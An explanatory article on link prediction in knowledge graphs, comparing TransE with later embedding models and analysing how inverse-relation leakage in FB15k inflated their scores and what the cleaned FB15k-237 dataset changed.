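# TransE and its successors on FB15k and FB15k-237: what the gap says about measured progress in knowledge graph completion

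## Link prediction, FB15k and the models compared

Knowledge graph completion is the task of predicting facts missing from a database of entities and relations. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers published a series of methods that beat TransE, a simple method from 2013, by wide margins on FB15k, the field's usual test dataset. On FB15k-237, a version of FB15k without its inverse and near-duplicate relations, several of these methods only matched TransE or did worse.

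*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap with ComplEx, a method from 2016. On FB15k, ComplEx ranked the correct answer in its top ten for 83.2% of test questions, compared with 62.4% for TransE. On FB15k-237, the figures were 42.3% for ComplEx and 47.5% for TransE. The change in order is a separate finding from the drop in scores, because a harder dataset could lower every score without changing the order. Some other successors of TransE still outperformed it on FB15k-237, but by a smaller margin than on FB15k.

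### Triples and missing links

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. One triple in Freebase, the knowledge graph that supplied the data for FB15k, is (Lil Wayne, born in, New Orleans). *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier et al., 2013), which introduced TransE, put Freebase at around 1.2 billion triples and more than 80 million entities. Many facts were still missing. *An overview of embedding models of entities and relationships* (Nguyen, 2017) reports that of the 3 million people in Freebase, 71% had no place of birth, 75% had no nationality and 94% had no parents on record.

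Link prediction means filling such gaps from the other facts in the graph. Removing the tail from the example gives the question (Lil Wayne, born in, ?). A method ranks every entity in the dataset, including people and films, from most to least plausible as the answer. TransE's list for this question began with New Orleans, Atlanta, Austin and St. Louis. All nine answers that Bordes and colleagues print are places, although TransE learns only from the training triples and receives no information about entity types. The patterns it learns can be coarse. For the positions on Costa Rica's football team, it ranked forward, defender, midfielder and goalkeeper first, followed by the baseball positions pitcher and infielder.

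TransE and the successors compared here are all embedding models, which learn a vector (a list of numbers) for every entity and every relation. A scoring function turns the three vectors of a triple into a single number that is higher for more plausible triples. The models differ in their scoring functions and in how they were trained, and the training differences matter a good deal.

### From ranks to metrics

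Each test triple yields two questions, one with the tail missing and one with the head missing. For each question, the model puts every entity in the empty slot in turn and scores the resulting triples. The triples are then sorted by score, and the evaluator records the rank of the correct entity. FB15k has 59,071 test triples and 14,951 entities, so a full evaluation has 118,142 questions with 14,951 candidates each.

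Many questions have more than one right answer. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, give the example of (Barack Obama, parent, ?) where the test triple has Natasha Obama as its tail. A model that ranks Malia Obama above Natasha has made no mistake, but a plain count of ranks would penalise it. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed to drop the other known correct answers from the list before reading off the rank. In symbols, with f as the scoring function, the filtered rank of the true tail t is

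The filtered rank of the correct tail t in a test triple (h, r, t) is 1 plus the number of entities e for which f(h, r, e) > f(h, r, t) and (h, r, e) is not in the dataset.

The raw rank omits the second condition. "Known" here means present in the training, validation or test triples. A correct candidate that is absent from all three still counts as an error, so even filtered scores can somewhat understate a model's accuracy.

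Three metrics summarise the ranks. Suppose a model faces three questions and places the correct answers 1st, 4th and 20th.

- Mean rank is the average of the ranks: (1 + 4 + 20) / 3 = 8.33. Lower is better.
- Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by each rank: (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.433. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
- Hits@10 is the percentage of questions whose correct answer ranks in the top ten: 2 out of 3, or 66.7%.

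The same change in a model's predictions can affect these metrics differently. If the third answer had come 2,000th instead of 20th, mean rank would jump to 668, MRR would slip to 0.417 and Hits@10 would not change. Rossi and colleagues say researchers have gradually moved away from mean rank because of this sensitivity to outliers. MRR depends mostly on the top of the list. If the first answer moved from 1st place to 2nd, MRR would drop from 0.433 to 0.267, while Hits@10 would again stay the same. All MRR and Hits@10 figures below are filtered unless marked "raw".

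### TransE

TransE treats a relation as a step through space. Adding the relation's vector to the head's vector should lead to the tail's vector, and the score is the negative of the distance by which the step misses:

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The letters now stand for vectors, and the double bars for a distance, either the sum of the absolute differences or the straight-line distance. A perfect fit scores 0, and anything else scores lower. Bordes and colleagues had hierarchies in mind. In a drawing of a family tree, for example, every step from parent to child goes in the same direction. They were also encouraged by earlier work on word vectors, where the step between a country and its capital was roughly constant even though no one had designed it that way.

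Training needs false triples as well as true ones, and a knowledge graph contains only facts that someone has entered as true. Bordes and colleagues manufactured the false ones by corruption: they took a training triple and replaced either its head or its tail, never both, with a random entity. They then minimised a margin loss,

L = Σ max(0, γ + ‖h + r − t‖ − ‖h′ + r − t′‖)

where h′ and t′ come from the corrupted triple, the sum runs over pairs of a true and a corrupted triple, and γ is the margin. On FB15k they set γ to 1. A true triple with a distance of 0.4 and a corrupted one with a distance of 0.9 then add 0.5 to the loss, and training shortens the first distance and lengthens the second. Once the corrupted triple's distance reaches 1.4, the pair adds nothing and training leaves it alone. The entity vectors have to keep length 1 throughout, because otherwise training could shrink the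 loss just by inflating them.

With 50 numbers per entity and per relation, TransE had 0.81 million parameters on FB15k, while RESCAL, an older model with a full matrix for every relation, had 87.8 million. TransE still performed better, with a Hits@10 of 47.1% against RESCAL's 44.1% and a mean rank of 125 against 683. Most of its accuracy depended on the relation vectors. A version without them, which can only place entities that tend to occur together near each other, reached a Hits@10 of 6.3%.

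TransE's geometry has an obvious weakness when one head has many correct tails under the same relation. The sum h + r is a single point, so the model has to place all of those tails near it. For these relations, TransE reached 65.7% when predicting the head but only 19.7% when predicting the tail. Part of that difference comes from the task itself, since picking out one particular tail among many is hard for any model, and the other models in the same comparison showed a similar pattern. Still, the weakness gave later researchers a natural target for improvement.

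### The successors

**DistMult.** Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, replaced TransE's addition with multiplication:

f(h, r, t) = Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ

DistMult multiplies the head, relation and tail entries at each position in the vectors and adds up the products. The relation vector thus sets how much agreement between head and tail counts at each position. DistMult has the same number of parameters as TransE. Swapping head and tail doesn't change the products, so (Lil Wayne, born in, New Orleans) and (New Orleans, born in, Lil Wayne) always get the same score.

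DistMult's claimed gain over TransE on FB15k was modest, with an MRR of 0.35 against 0.32 and a Hits@10 of 57.7% against 53.9%. The paper's abstract reports a much larger gap in Hits@10, 73.2% against 54.7%. Those figures come from a subset of FB15k limited to frequent relations, and the higher one is for a version of DistMult initialized with entity vectors already trained on text. Plain DistMult scored 58.5% on that subset, less than four percentage points ahead of TransE.

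**ComplEx.** Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, kept DistMult's product but filled the vectors with complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part:

f(h, r, t) = Re( Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ )

Re means the real part, and the bar over t marks the complex conjugate, which flips the sign of the imaginary part. The conjugate applies only to the tail, so swapping the two entities can now change the score. With one-dimensional vectors, let the first entity be 1, the second i and the relation i. The triple from first to second scores Re(1 · i · (−i)) = 1, and the reversed triple scores Re(i · i · 1) = −1. If the relation's entries are all real, the score is the same in both directions, as in DistMult.

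On FB15k, Trouillon and colleagues reported an MRR of 0.692 for ComplEx, 0.654 for DistMult and 0.380 for TransE, with Hits@10 at 84.0%, 82.4% and 64.1%. They used their own implementations of both older models. DistMult already had most of ComplEx's lead over TransE. That lead also depends heavily on filtering, although filtering is the fairer procedure. On raw MRR the three models scored 0.242, 0.242 and 0.221, probably because a model that fits its training triples closely ranks them at the top of the list, where they push the test answer down unless they are filtered out.

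**ConvE.** *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) introduced ConvE, which borrows a technique from image recognition. ConvE folds the head's vector and the relation's vector into two small grids and stacks one on the other. It then slides small learned filters over the stack, flattens the output and compresses it into a vector of the same length as an entity's. The score is the inner product of that vector and the tail's vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This design was meant to get more features out of short vectors, and on FB15k-237 ConvE beat a DistMult model with eight times as many parameters on most metrics.

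ConvE's claim to improve on TransE is indirect, because the paper's main results list DistMult and ComplEx as the older embedding models and leave out TransE. On FB15k, ConvE scored an MRR of 0.657 and a Hits@10 of 83.1%, slightly below ComplEx. These are revised figures. According to a July 2018 note in the paper's version history, the first author could not replicate the FB15k scores originally reported.

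**RotatE.** Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, returned to TransE's idea of a relation as a movement from head to tail, but made the movement a rotation:

f(h, r, t) = −‖h ∘ r − t‖, with |rᵢ| = 1 for every i

The vectors are complex again, and the circle stands for multiplication entry by entry. Multiplying by a complex number of size 1 rotates a point around the origin without changing its distance from it, so each relation is a list of angles. This fixes a defect in TransE. If a relation holds in both directions, as marriage does, TransE requires both h + r = t and t + r = h. That is possible only if r is zero, which gives both spouses the same vector. With rotation, the relation can be a half turn, and the spouses can have different vectors because two half turns lead back to the start.

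Sun and colleagues reported an MRR of 0.797 for RotatE on FB15k, against 0.463 for TransE, and a Hits@10 of 88.4% against 74.9%. On FB15k-237 they reported a far smaller lead in MRR, 0.338 against 0.294.

The model in *TuckER* (Balažević, Allen and Hospedales, 2019) learns a shared pool of what the paper calls "prototype" relation matrices. Each relation's vector is a list of mixing weights, and the weighted sum of the prototypes gives that relation its own matrix. The model multiplies this matrix by the head's vector on one side and the tail's on the other. It is general enough to include DistMult and ComplEx as special cases, in which most entries of the pool are fixed at zero.

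Balažević and her co-authors claimed that TuckER had the best results across the standard datasets, and Akrami and colleagues list its MRR on FB15k as 0.79. The TuckER paper's argument against TransE is partly theoretical. TuckER is fully expressive, meaning that for any labelling of all possible triples as true or false, some choice of vectors and prototypes reproduces the labels. TransE lacks this property because its geometry forces contradictions between certain relations.

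It is unclear how strong that argument is. The guarantee applies when the entity vectors have as many dimensions as there are entities, and Balažević and colleagues want far fewer, so that the model has to generalise instead of memorising. Bordes and colleagues had already found that Structured Embeddings, an older model that can represent everything TransE can, did worse on FB15k, with a Hits@10 of 39.8% against TransE's 47.1%. It also fitted the training data worse. They attributed both results to the difficulty of optimising a more flexible model.

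The claims are also hard to add together because TransE's reported scores kept rising. Its Hits@10 on FB15k was 47.1% in the original paper, 53.9% in the DistMult paper, 64.1% in the ComplEx paper and 74.9% in the RotatE paper, all with the same scoring function. ComplEx beat the TransE that Trouillon and colleagues trained by 20 points, but it would have beaten the one that Sun and colleagues cited by only 9. Yang and colleagues attributed their better TransE mainly to a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the vectors during training. *Knowledge Base Completion* (Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst, 2017) recounts how two later groups also raised DistMult's scores, one by changing the loss function and the training settings, the other by changing only the settings. New models often came with new loss functions, as Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020) point out in *You Can Teach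 an Old Dog New Tricks!*, so comparing two published scores rarely isolates the effect of the scoring function.

### Where FB15k came from

Bordes and colleagues built FB15k to have, in their words, "a small data set to experiment on". They kept the Freebase entities that also appear in the Wikilinks database, and required each entity and relation to have at least 100 mentions in Freebase. They also removed relations whose names mark them as the reverse of another, such as "!/people/person/nationality", the reverse of "/people/person/nationality". Many inverse pairs remained in which each direction has its own name.

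The remaining data contained 592,213 triples over 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. A random split assigned 483,142 triples to training, 50,000 to validation (for choosing settings) and 59,071 to the test. Because the split treated each triple independently, closely related triples could end up in different sets.

A large share of the facts concern films, actors, awards and sports, and the facts are spread unevenly across relations. Yang and colleagues found that only 401 relations had at least 100 training examples, and these hold 560,209 of the triples, about 95%. The other 944 relations average about 34 triples each. Bordes and colleagues classified only about a quarter of the relations as one-to-one. The rest link one entity to many on at least one side, which makes them harder to represent with TransE's geometry.

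Bordes and colleagues also extracted a larger dataset from Freebase, with a million entities and 17.5 million training triples, but memory and time limits kept them from running several of the rival models on it. FB15k was small enough for everyone to use, which probably helped it spread. The DistMult paper reused its exact split a year later and called link prediction the "canonical" task. In 2016 Trouillon and colleagues described MRR and Hits@10 as the standard measures for FB15k and for WN18, its companion dataset of word relations, and in 2020 Akrami and colleagues called FB15k and WN18 "de facto benchmark datasets".

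Researchers kept using FB15k for years after its main defect was public. Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen pointed out in 2015 that many of its test triples are training triples in reverse, and they built FB15k-237 in response. Dettmers and colleagues list several 2016 papers that still used FB15k without addressing the problem, and suggest this happened because nobody had yet measured how severe it was. They advised researchers to stop using FB15k but still reported ConvE's scores on it, as Sun and colleagues did for RotatE in 2019.

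## How FB15k's training data gives away its test answers

### One fact, two triples

James Ivory directed the film *A Room with a View*. Freebase stored this fact as two triples, (A Room With A View, directed by, James Ivory) and (James Ivory, film, A Room With A View). The two relations have unrelated names because each relation in Freebase belongs to a type of entity. "Directed by" (/film/film/directed_by) is a property of films, and "film" (/film/director/film) is a property of directors. Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comprehensive Analysis of Freebase and Dataset Creation for Robust Evaluation* that this was deliberate, so that people could search the graph from either end. Every new fact entered Freebase as such a pair. Freebase also recorded which relations were inverses of each other, using a special relation called reverse_property. The triple (directed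 by, reverse_property, film) links these two relations.

FB15k still contained pairs of inverse relations like "directed by" and "film", and the random split could put a triple in the test set and its inverse in the training set. About 82% of all triples went into training, so if a test triple's inverse is in FB15k, there is roughly an 82% chance that the inverse is in the training data.

Suppose the first Ivory triple is in the test set and the second is in the training set. The model has to answer (A Room With A View, directed by, ?) after training on a triple that links Ivory to the same film. It can do so by learning that "directed by" is the inverse of "film" from the many other films that have both triples in the training set. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017), which introduced another link prediction model, describes a large part of the task as reduced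 to memorization.

The makers of FB13, another Freebase dataset, were already guarding against this kind of problem in 2013. According to *A survey of embedding models of entities and relationships* (2017), they dropped test triples whose entities also appeared in the training data in another relation or order.

### Mediator nodes and concatenated edges

Some facts don't fit into a triple, which has room for only two entities. An award nomination, for example, involves an award, one or more nominees, a film and a date. Freebase created an extra node for the nomination itself, called a mediator node or compound value type, and linked everything else to it. *FB15k-CVT* (Iferroudjene, Charpenay and Zimmermann, 2023) gives two more examples: a political office that someone held between two dates, and a sum of money in a particular currency.

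FB15k has no mediator nodes. It has shortcuts across them, which Akrami and colleagues call concatenated edges. Take two triples that meet at the node for a nomination:

- (BAFTA Award for Best Film, nominees, *node*)
- (*node*, nominated for, A Room With A View)

Joining them and dropping the node gives a single triple from the award to the film, whose relation is named "nominees . nominated for". Of FB15k's 1,345 relations, 707 are concatenations like this one, and they account for 396,148 of its 592,213 triples, about two thirds. Iferroudjene and colleagues attribute the joining to Bordes and colleagues, but it seems more likely that the triples were already joined in Freebase, because Akrami and colleagues found all but 1,201 of them in a copy from May 2013.

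Concatenation added to the redundancy in two ways. First, it created more inverse pairs. Both of the original triples have inverses, so the path across the node also runs from the film to the award, producing a second concatenated triple with the same fact in reverse.

The other source of leakage is near-duplicate relations. A shortcut between two entities discards everything else attached to the mediator node, which is sometimes all that distinguished one relation from another. For example, Freebase records the position a football player has had over a whole career and, through a mediator node, the position the player has on a particular team. Without the team, the two relations link almost the same positions to the same players, because most players keep one position throughout their careers. The career relation shares 87% of its entity pairs with the team relation, and the team relation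 shares 97% of its pairs with the career relation.

Akrami and colleagues call two relations duplicates if each shares more than 80% of its entity pairs with the other. They found 84 such pairs of relations in FB15k, plus 67 pairs that overlap to the same degree once the heads and tails of one relation are swapped. At least one of the two relations is a concatenation in 80 of the 84 cases and in 63 of the 67. Most of this redundancy is therefore a by-product of how Freebase and FB15k represent facts, and tells us little about films or football. (Concatenation also produced many of FB15k's Cartesian product relations, in which every head goes with every tail.)

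### How many test answers leak

Counting the inverse pairs exactly requires Freebase's own list of inverse relations from about the time Bordes and colleagues took their data. When Akrami and colleagues asked them for the date, they no longer remembered it, so Akrami's group compared FB15k with the archived copies of Freebase. The May 5, 2013 copy matched best, containing 99.54% of FB15k's triples.

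Using the reverse_property records in that copy, they found that 338,340 of the 483,142 training triples (70.0%) and 41,529 of the 59,071 test triples (70.3%) have their inverse in the training set. The percentages are nearly equal because a random split gives every triple the same chance of having its inverse in training. They also imply that around 86% of all FB15k triples have an inverse somewhere in the dataset. Another 4,992 test triples have their inverse in the test set, which does no harm by itself because the model never trains on that set.

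Near-duplicates are a much smaller source of leakage. Only 2,701 test triples have a duplicate in training in the same direction, and 1,847 have one in the opposite direction.

A higher figure, 80.9%, often appears in place of the 70.3%. *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (Toutanova and Chen, 2015) gives it for a broader measure, the share of test triples whose two entities are linked in the training data by any relation, in either direction. For example, a test triple that gives a person's place of birth counts towards the 80.9% if the person also died in that city and the training set contains the place of death, even though a place of death doesn't determine a place of birth. Dettmers and colleagues are among those who quote the figure as though it counted only inverse relations.

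The two shares differ by 10.6 percentage points, or roughly 6,300 test triples. Some of these have near-duplicates in training, while others involve relations that tend to occur together. Toutanova and Chen mention that someone who lives in a city is likely to work there too, and a method that predicts a person's workplace from their home is making a real inference. The 70.3% is therefore the better measure of test leakage through inverse pairs, and the 80.9% is more useful as an upper limit on how many answers a method could find by looking only at direct links between the two entities.

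### Finding the answers without embeddings

Toutanova and Chen came very close to that limit with a model that learns no vectors at all. Their observed-feature model describes a candidate triple (h, r, t) by a long list of yes-or-no features, of three kinds:

- Is there a training triple (h, q, t), for some other relation q? There is a separate feature for every combination of q and r.
- Is there a training triple (t, q, h), which runs the opposite way? Again, every combination of q and r has its own feature.
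- Which entity is the head of r, and which is the tail? These features capture how common an entity is in each position. The United States, for instance, is a common answer to questions about nationality.

Each feature has a weight, and the score of a triple is the sum of the weights of the features that apply:

f(h, r, t) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(h, r, t)

where φₖ is 1 if feature k applies and 0 otherwise. To learn the weights, Toutanova and Chen turned the scores into probabilities,

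p(t | h, r) = exp f(h, r, t) / Σ exp f(h, r, t′)

and adjusted the weights to make the correct entities in the training triples as probable as possible. The sum runs over competing entities t′, of which they sampled 200 for each question. They did the same for missing heads.

The Ivory example depends on a feature of the second kind, which applies when the question is about "directed by" and the candidate is linked to the film by "film". In training, this feature often applies to the right director and rarely to anyone else, so its weight becomes large. On the test question, Ivory gets that weight, and almost no other entity gets anything comparable. The film's producer may also be linked to it, but by a relation that is weaker evidence of having directed it.

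On FB15k this model reached an MRR of 0.822 and a Hits@10 of 87.0%. With the link features alone, it reached an MRR of 0.779 and a Hits@10 of 80.4%, just short of the 80.9% of test triples for which a direct link exists. With the entity features alone, its MRR was 0.216. The best embedding model in the same comparison, a combination of DistMult and a simpler model, reached an MRR of 0.659, and that result depended on narrowing the candidates to entities of a suitable type. Plain DistMult reached 0.555.

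Toutanova and Chen trained their DistMult with the same loss function as the observed-feature model and gave it 500 numbers per entity, so weak training does not obviously explain the gap. They were surprised that the embedding models had not picked up such a strong signal. DistMult's Hits@10 of 79.7% was close to that of the link features, but it ranked the correct answer first less often, so its MRR was lower. Four years later, the highest FB15k MRR in the original papers on the five successors was RotatE's 0.797, still below 0.822.

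Dettmers and colleagues used an even simpler inverse model, with no weights to learn. For each pair of relations in the training data, it checks how often a triple (s, r₁, o) has a matching triple (o, r₂, s). Even for perfect inverses, this share is well below 100%, because the random split puts some of the matching triples in the validation and test sets. Dettmers and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 0.99 minus the fraction of triples held out for validation and testing. For FB15k that fraction is 0.184, so two relations count as inverses if they match at least about 81% of the time.

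To answer a test question, the rule-based model looks for inverse matches outside the test set. If it finds k of them, it assigns the correct answer a random rank from 1 to k. If it finds none, it assigns a completely random rank. It achieved an MRR of 0.660 on FB15k, against 0.657 for ConvE, and ranked the correct answer first for 65.8% of questions, against 55.8% for ConvE.

The rule's Hits@10 was 66.0%, far below ConvE's 83.1%, and its mean rank was 2,501 against ConvE's 51. The rule either ranks the answer first or gives no information about where it belongs. Filtering helps explain why a match so reliably puts the answer first. For the question (James Ivory, film, ?), the inverse triples in the training data point to other Ivory films as well as the one in the test triple. The other films are known correct answers because their own triples are also in FB15k, so the filtered ranking removes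 them and usually leaves just one match.

Akrami and colleagues built a similar rule, treating relations as linked when their entity pairs overlap by more than 80%. It ranked the correct answer first for 71.6% of questions. (They give 68.9% for the rule of Dettmers and colleagues, probably from before a March 2018 bug fix that slightly lowered its FB15k scores.) Freebase's official list of inverses would yield slightly less, 70.3%, probably because overlap also picks up near-duplicates, which reverse_property does not cover.

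The best embedding model in their runs was RotatE, which ranked the correct answer first 73.8% of the time, about two percentage points more than the rule. AMIE, an older system that searches the training data for rules, did better than both, at 75.1%. AMIE's rules can be looser than strict inverses. For example, one predicts that people were born in a place where they have lived.

On FB15k-237 the overlap rule ranked the correct answer first only 1.1% of the time. None of the embedding models fell nearly that far, so they must have learned regularities besides inverse pairs.

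### Whether embedding models use the leak

A rule can match RotatE's accuracy on FB15k, but that doesn't prove that RotatE gets its answers the same way. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues found more direct evidence by training several embedding models on two versions of the full Freebase, one with both halves of every inverse pair and one with only one half of each. Without the full pairs, ComplEx's MRR fell from 0.92 to 0.62 and TransE's from 0.88 to 0.57.

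The leak is a more plausible explanation for the drop than the smaller dataset. Removing one half of each pair also cuts the data from 244 million triples to 134 million, which could account for some of the drop because models generally do worse with less data. But the researchers also reported separate results for relations with and without an inverse in Freebase. ComplEx fell from 0.94 to 0.61 on relations with an inverse, but only from 0.69 to 0.67 on those without one. If the smaller amount of data were the main cause, scores should have fallen noticeably in both groups. These results also show that the leak is not limited to small datasets. Any random split of Freebase that separates the halves of inverse pairs will have the same problem.

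TransE's drop at this scale was about as large as ComplEx's, so the margin between the two models barely changed.

### Whether the test matches any real use

Akrami and colleagues argue that the leaked questions would not come up in practice. Freebase created both halves of an inverse pair at the same time, so a missing fact was missing in both directions. If Freebase had no birthplace for someone, it could not list that person among the people born in the place either. A curator who had one half would already have the other and would not need a model to predict it. On this view, 70% of FB15k's test questions describe a situation that never occurs. This is a more basic flaw than being too easy, because a model can be very good at these questions and still be no help with the facts that are actually missing.

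For the pairs marked by reverse_property, this argument seems right to the extent that Freebase always added both halves. It is weaker for other kinds of redundancy, as Akrami and colleagues acknowledge. Some relations are correlated without being inverses, and sometimes the way people collect data leaves one half of a pair missing. Someone merging two databases, for example, might have directors listed by film in one and films listed by director in the other. Filling in the missing direction would then be a real task, but a rule like the ones above could do it, and a rule needs less compute than an embedding model and is easier to check. Correlated relations are a better case for embedding models, because the link between two entities is then evidence for an answer but not proof of it.

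Akrami and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using FB15k. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues also see no benefit in keeping inverse triples, but say that anyone who keeps them should put both triples in a pair on the same side of the split. With both Ivory triples in the test set, a model would have to work out who directed the film from other facts, as it would for a film whose director was missing from Freebase. This kind of split could have kept every relation in FB15k, although near-duplicates would also have had to be kept on the same side. Toutanova and Chen removed relations instead.

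## How FB15k-237 was built and what the cleaning changed

In 2015, Toutanova and Chen cut FB15k down to a dataset meant to test only the harder inferences. They assumed that anyone completing a knowledge graph would already have filled in whatever follows from an inverse or symmetric relation. They named the dataset FB15KSelected, but later papers call it FB15k-237, after the 237 relations left in it.

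### The four steps

1. Keep the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k, a subset that Yang and colleagues had already used, and drop the other 944.
2. Compare the entity pairs of every two relations. If at least 97% of the pairs match, the relations are near-duplicates. If at least 97% match after swapping heads and tails, they are inverses.
3. Keep one relation from each set of near-duplicates or inverses, which leaves 237, and drop all triples of the others.
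4. Drop every validation or test triple whose two entities also appear together in a training triple, whatever the relation and the direction.

The comparison caught inverse pairs such as "/award/award_nominee" and "/award_nominee/award". Toutanova and Chen must have compared the relations across all of FB15k, because the random split put only about 82% of a relation's inverse triples in the training set, and hardly any inverse pair would have reached 97% there.

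The direct-link filter in step 4 catches redundancy that the 97% threshold misses. For example, the two relations for football positions described earlier overlap by only 87% when measured from one side, so a strict threshold would keep both. A test triple about a player's position would then often have a near-copy in the training set, and the filter drops such test triples. The filter also handles symmetric relations such as marriage, where the reversed triple has the same relation, so step 3 has no second relation to remove.

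WN18RR, a cleaned version of WN18, gives an idea of what happens without the filter. Dettmers and colleagues, who made it, say they followed the same procedure, but they evidently left out the last step. According to Akrami and colleagues, 1,052 of its 3,134 test triples have symmetric relations and still have their reverse in the training set. The inverse rule that Dettmers and colleagues wrote reaches an MRR of 0.35 on WN18RR, compared with 0.010 on FB15k-237.

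### Sizes before and after

| | FB15k | FB15k-237 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 1,345 | 237 | 17.6% |
| Entities | 14,951 | 14,541 | 97.3% |
| Training triples | 483,142 | 272,115 | 56.3% |
| Validation triples | 50,000 | 17,535 | 35.1% |
| Test triples | 59,071 | 20,466 | 34.6% |

The share of test triples with a direct link in the training set went from 80.9% to zero. (Akrami and colleagues print the size of the new test set as 20,046, but that looks like a typing error, since their own counts by type of relation add up to 20,466.)

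These sizes allow a rough estimate of how much each step removed. The 944 rarer relations held about 32,000 triples, or 5% of FB15k. Because the original split was random, the 237 relations should have kept about the same share of test triples as of training triples, 56.3%, or some 33,300. The test set now has 20,466, so the direct-link filter must have removed around 12,800, nearly four in ten of those left by the earlier steps. Removing redundant relations accounts for most of the remaining loss, somewhat more than 220,000 triples across the three sets.

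*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) reports that the published FB15k-237 also lacks 71 entities that still had triples on the 237 relations. Toutanova and Chen do not mention removing them. These entities were not obscure, since they had 4,555 training triples, about 64 each. The loss is less than 2% of the training set, which is probably too little to affect a comparison of models.

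### Toutanova and Chen's results

Toutanova and Chen tested the same kinds of model on both datasets. The scores below are MRRs. In both columns, the models ranked only entities of a suitable type, so some FB15k scores differ from those given earlier.

| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity frequency only | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Direct links only | 0.791 | 0.063 |
| Entity frequency and direct links | 0.821 | 0.226 |
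| DistMult | 0.631 | 0.253 |
| DistMult plus a simpler embedding model | 0.659 | 0.266 |

The direct-link model scores far lower on FB15k-237 because no correct answer in the test set is directly linked to the query entity in the training set. The model can only narrow the candidates to entities of the right type.

The frequency model ranks answers by how common they are and ignores the entity in the question, so it gives the same list of likely nationalities for every person. Its MRR rose slightly on FB15k-237, so the remaining questions are not harder in every respect. DistMult does use the entity, but its MRR lead over the frequency model fell from 0.414 on FB15k to 0.018 on FB15k-237. Its lead on FB15k-237 was somewhat clearer in Hits@10, at 40.8% against 35.6%.

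The best model without embeddings clearly beat the embedding models on FB15k, but on FB15k-237 the best embedding model led by 0.266 to 0.235.

Toutanova and Chen did not run TransE on the new dataset, and for FB15k they only copied its score from the DistMult paper. Their results therefore show that scores fell, but not what happened to the lead that DistMult and other successors had over TransE, and evidence on that came only from later work. Dettmers and colleagues later measured an MRR of 0.241 for DistMult on FB15k-237, close to Toutanova and Chen's figure, but could not reproduce the generally higher scores for basic models in another 2015 paper by Toutanova and several co-authors.

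### Changes besides the leak

The cleaning that turned FB15k into FB15k-237 changed several things besides removing the leak. The difference between a model's scores on the two datasets therefore reflects more than how much the model relied on leaked answers.

The training set lost 44% of its triples. Much of what was removed was redundant, because a dropped inverse repeated the fact in the triple that stayed, but most of the facts on the 944 rarer relations were lost. The average relation now has 1,148 training triples instead of 359, which should make its vector easier to learn. Relations that join two Freebase relations across a mediator node still make up the majority, 144 of the 237 by Iferroudjene and colleagues' count.

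The cleaning also changed the mix of relation types in the test set. Akrami and colleagues count 5.8% of relations in the FB15k-237 test set as one-to-one, compared with about a quarter in FB15k. One-to-one relations account for only 192 of FB15k-237's 20,466 test triples, while many-to-many relations account for 14,696, or 72%. If anything, this shift should have hurt TransE, whose geometry suits one-to-one relations best.

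Keeping only one relation from each inverse pair also upset the balance between one-to-many and many-to-one relations. The inverse of a one-to-many relation is many-to-one, so a dataset that includes both has roughly equal numbers of each type. The FB15k-237 test set has 4,285 many-to-one triples and 1,293 one-to-many triples. This imbalance affects head and tail prediction differently, because finding the head of a many-to-one relation such as nationality is much harder than finding the tail.

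Guo, Sun and Hu (2019), in *Learning to Exploit Long-term Relational Dependencies in Knowledge Graphs*, noticed that many methods on FB15k-237 ranked the correct tail first about 30% of the time, but the correct head only about 10% of the time. They considered the dataset questionable partly for this reason. The imbalance does not obviously favour one model over another, but averaging the results for head and tail predictions hides it.

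They also suspected that removing inverses makes the graph less connected, which would matter for their own model because it learns from chains of facts. This complaint is weaker because any method can add a reversed copy of each training triple under a new relation name, as theirs does. The copies restore the connections without revealing test answers, because they come only from the training set.

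### How much of ConvE's fall the leak explains

Akrami and colleagues split ConvE's FB15k results by whether the questions came from relations with redundant partners, which helps to separate the effect of the leak from that of the other changes.

| Test questions | MRR | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k, all | 0.698 | 85.6% |
| FB15k, with redundant partners | 0.734 | 88.8% |
| FB15k, without redundant partners | 0.454 | 61.2% |
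| FB15k-237, all | 0.305 | 48.1% |

If leaked questions were the only reason for the drop, ConvE should have scored about 0.454 on FB15k-237, but it scored 0.305. Setting those questions aside removes about 0.244 (62%) of the total drop of 0.393, and the remaining 0.149 needs another explanation.

The direct-link filter is a likely cause of the gap. Even when a test question has no inverse or near-duplicate in FB15k, the training set often links its two entities by some related fact. Such questions count as non-redundant in the FB15k split, but the filter removes them from FB15k-237. Cartesian product relations, where every head goes with every tail, explain very little of the gap. ConvE had an MRR of 0.881 on them, but it still scored 0.444 on the FB15k relations that were neither redundant nor Cartesian products.

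The 62% is a rough figure. The 0.454 comes from a model trained on all of FB15k, including the inverse pairs, and training on cleaned data might have raised or lowered its score on the same questions. Relations without redundant partners may also be easier or harder than the others. A better test would keep the questions fixed and change only the training set. Still, a gap of 0.149 is large enough that it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between the two datasets to the leak.

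### Objections to the cleaning

Akrami and colleagues object that the direct-link filter can throw away useful information. They give the example of place of birth and place of death, which are different facts but may share many pairs because many people die in the city where they were born. Someone could reasonably guess a person's place of birth from their place of death. Toutanova and Chen conceded that direct links could "legitimately" be present in a realistic scenario, but removed them to avoid trivial cases that the comparison of relations had missed.

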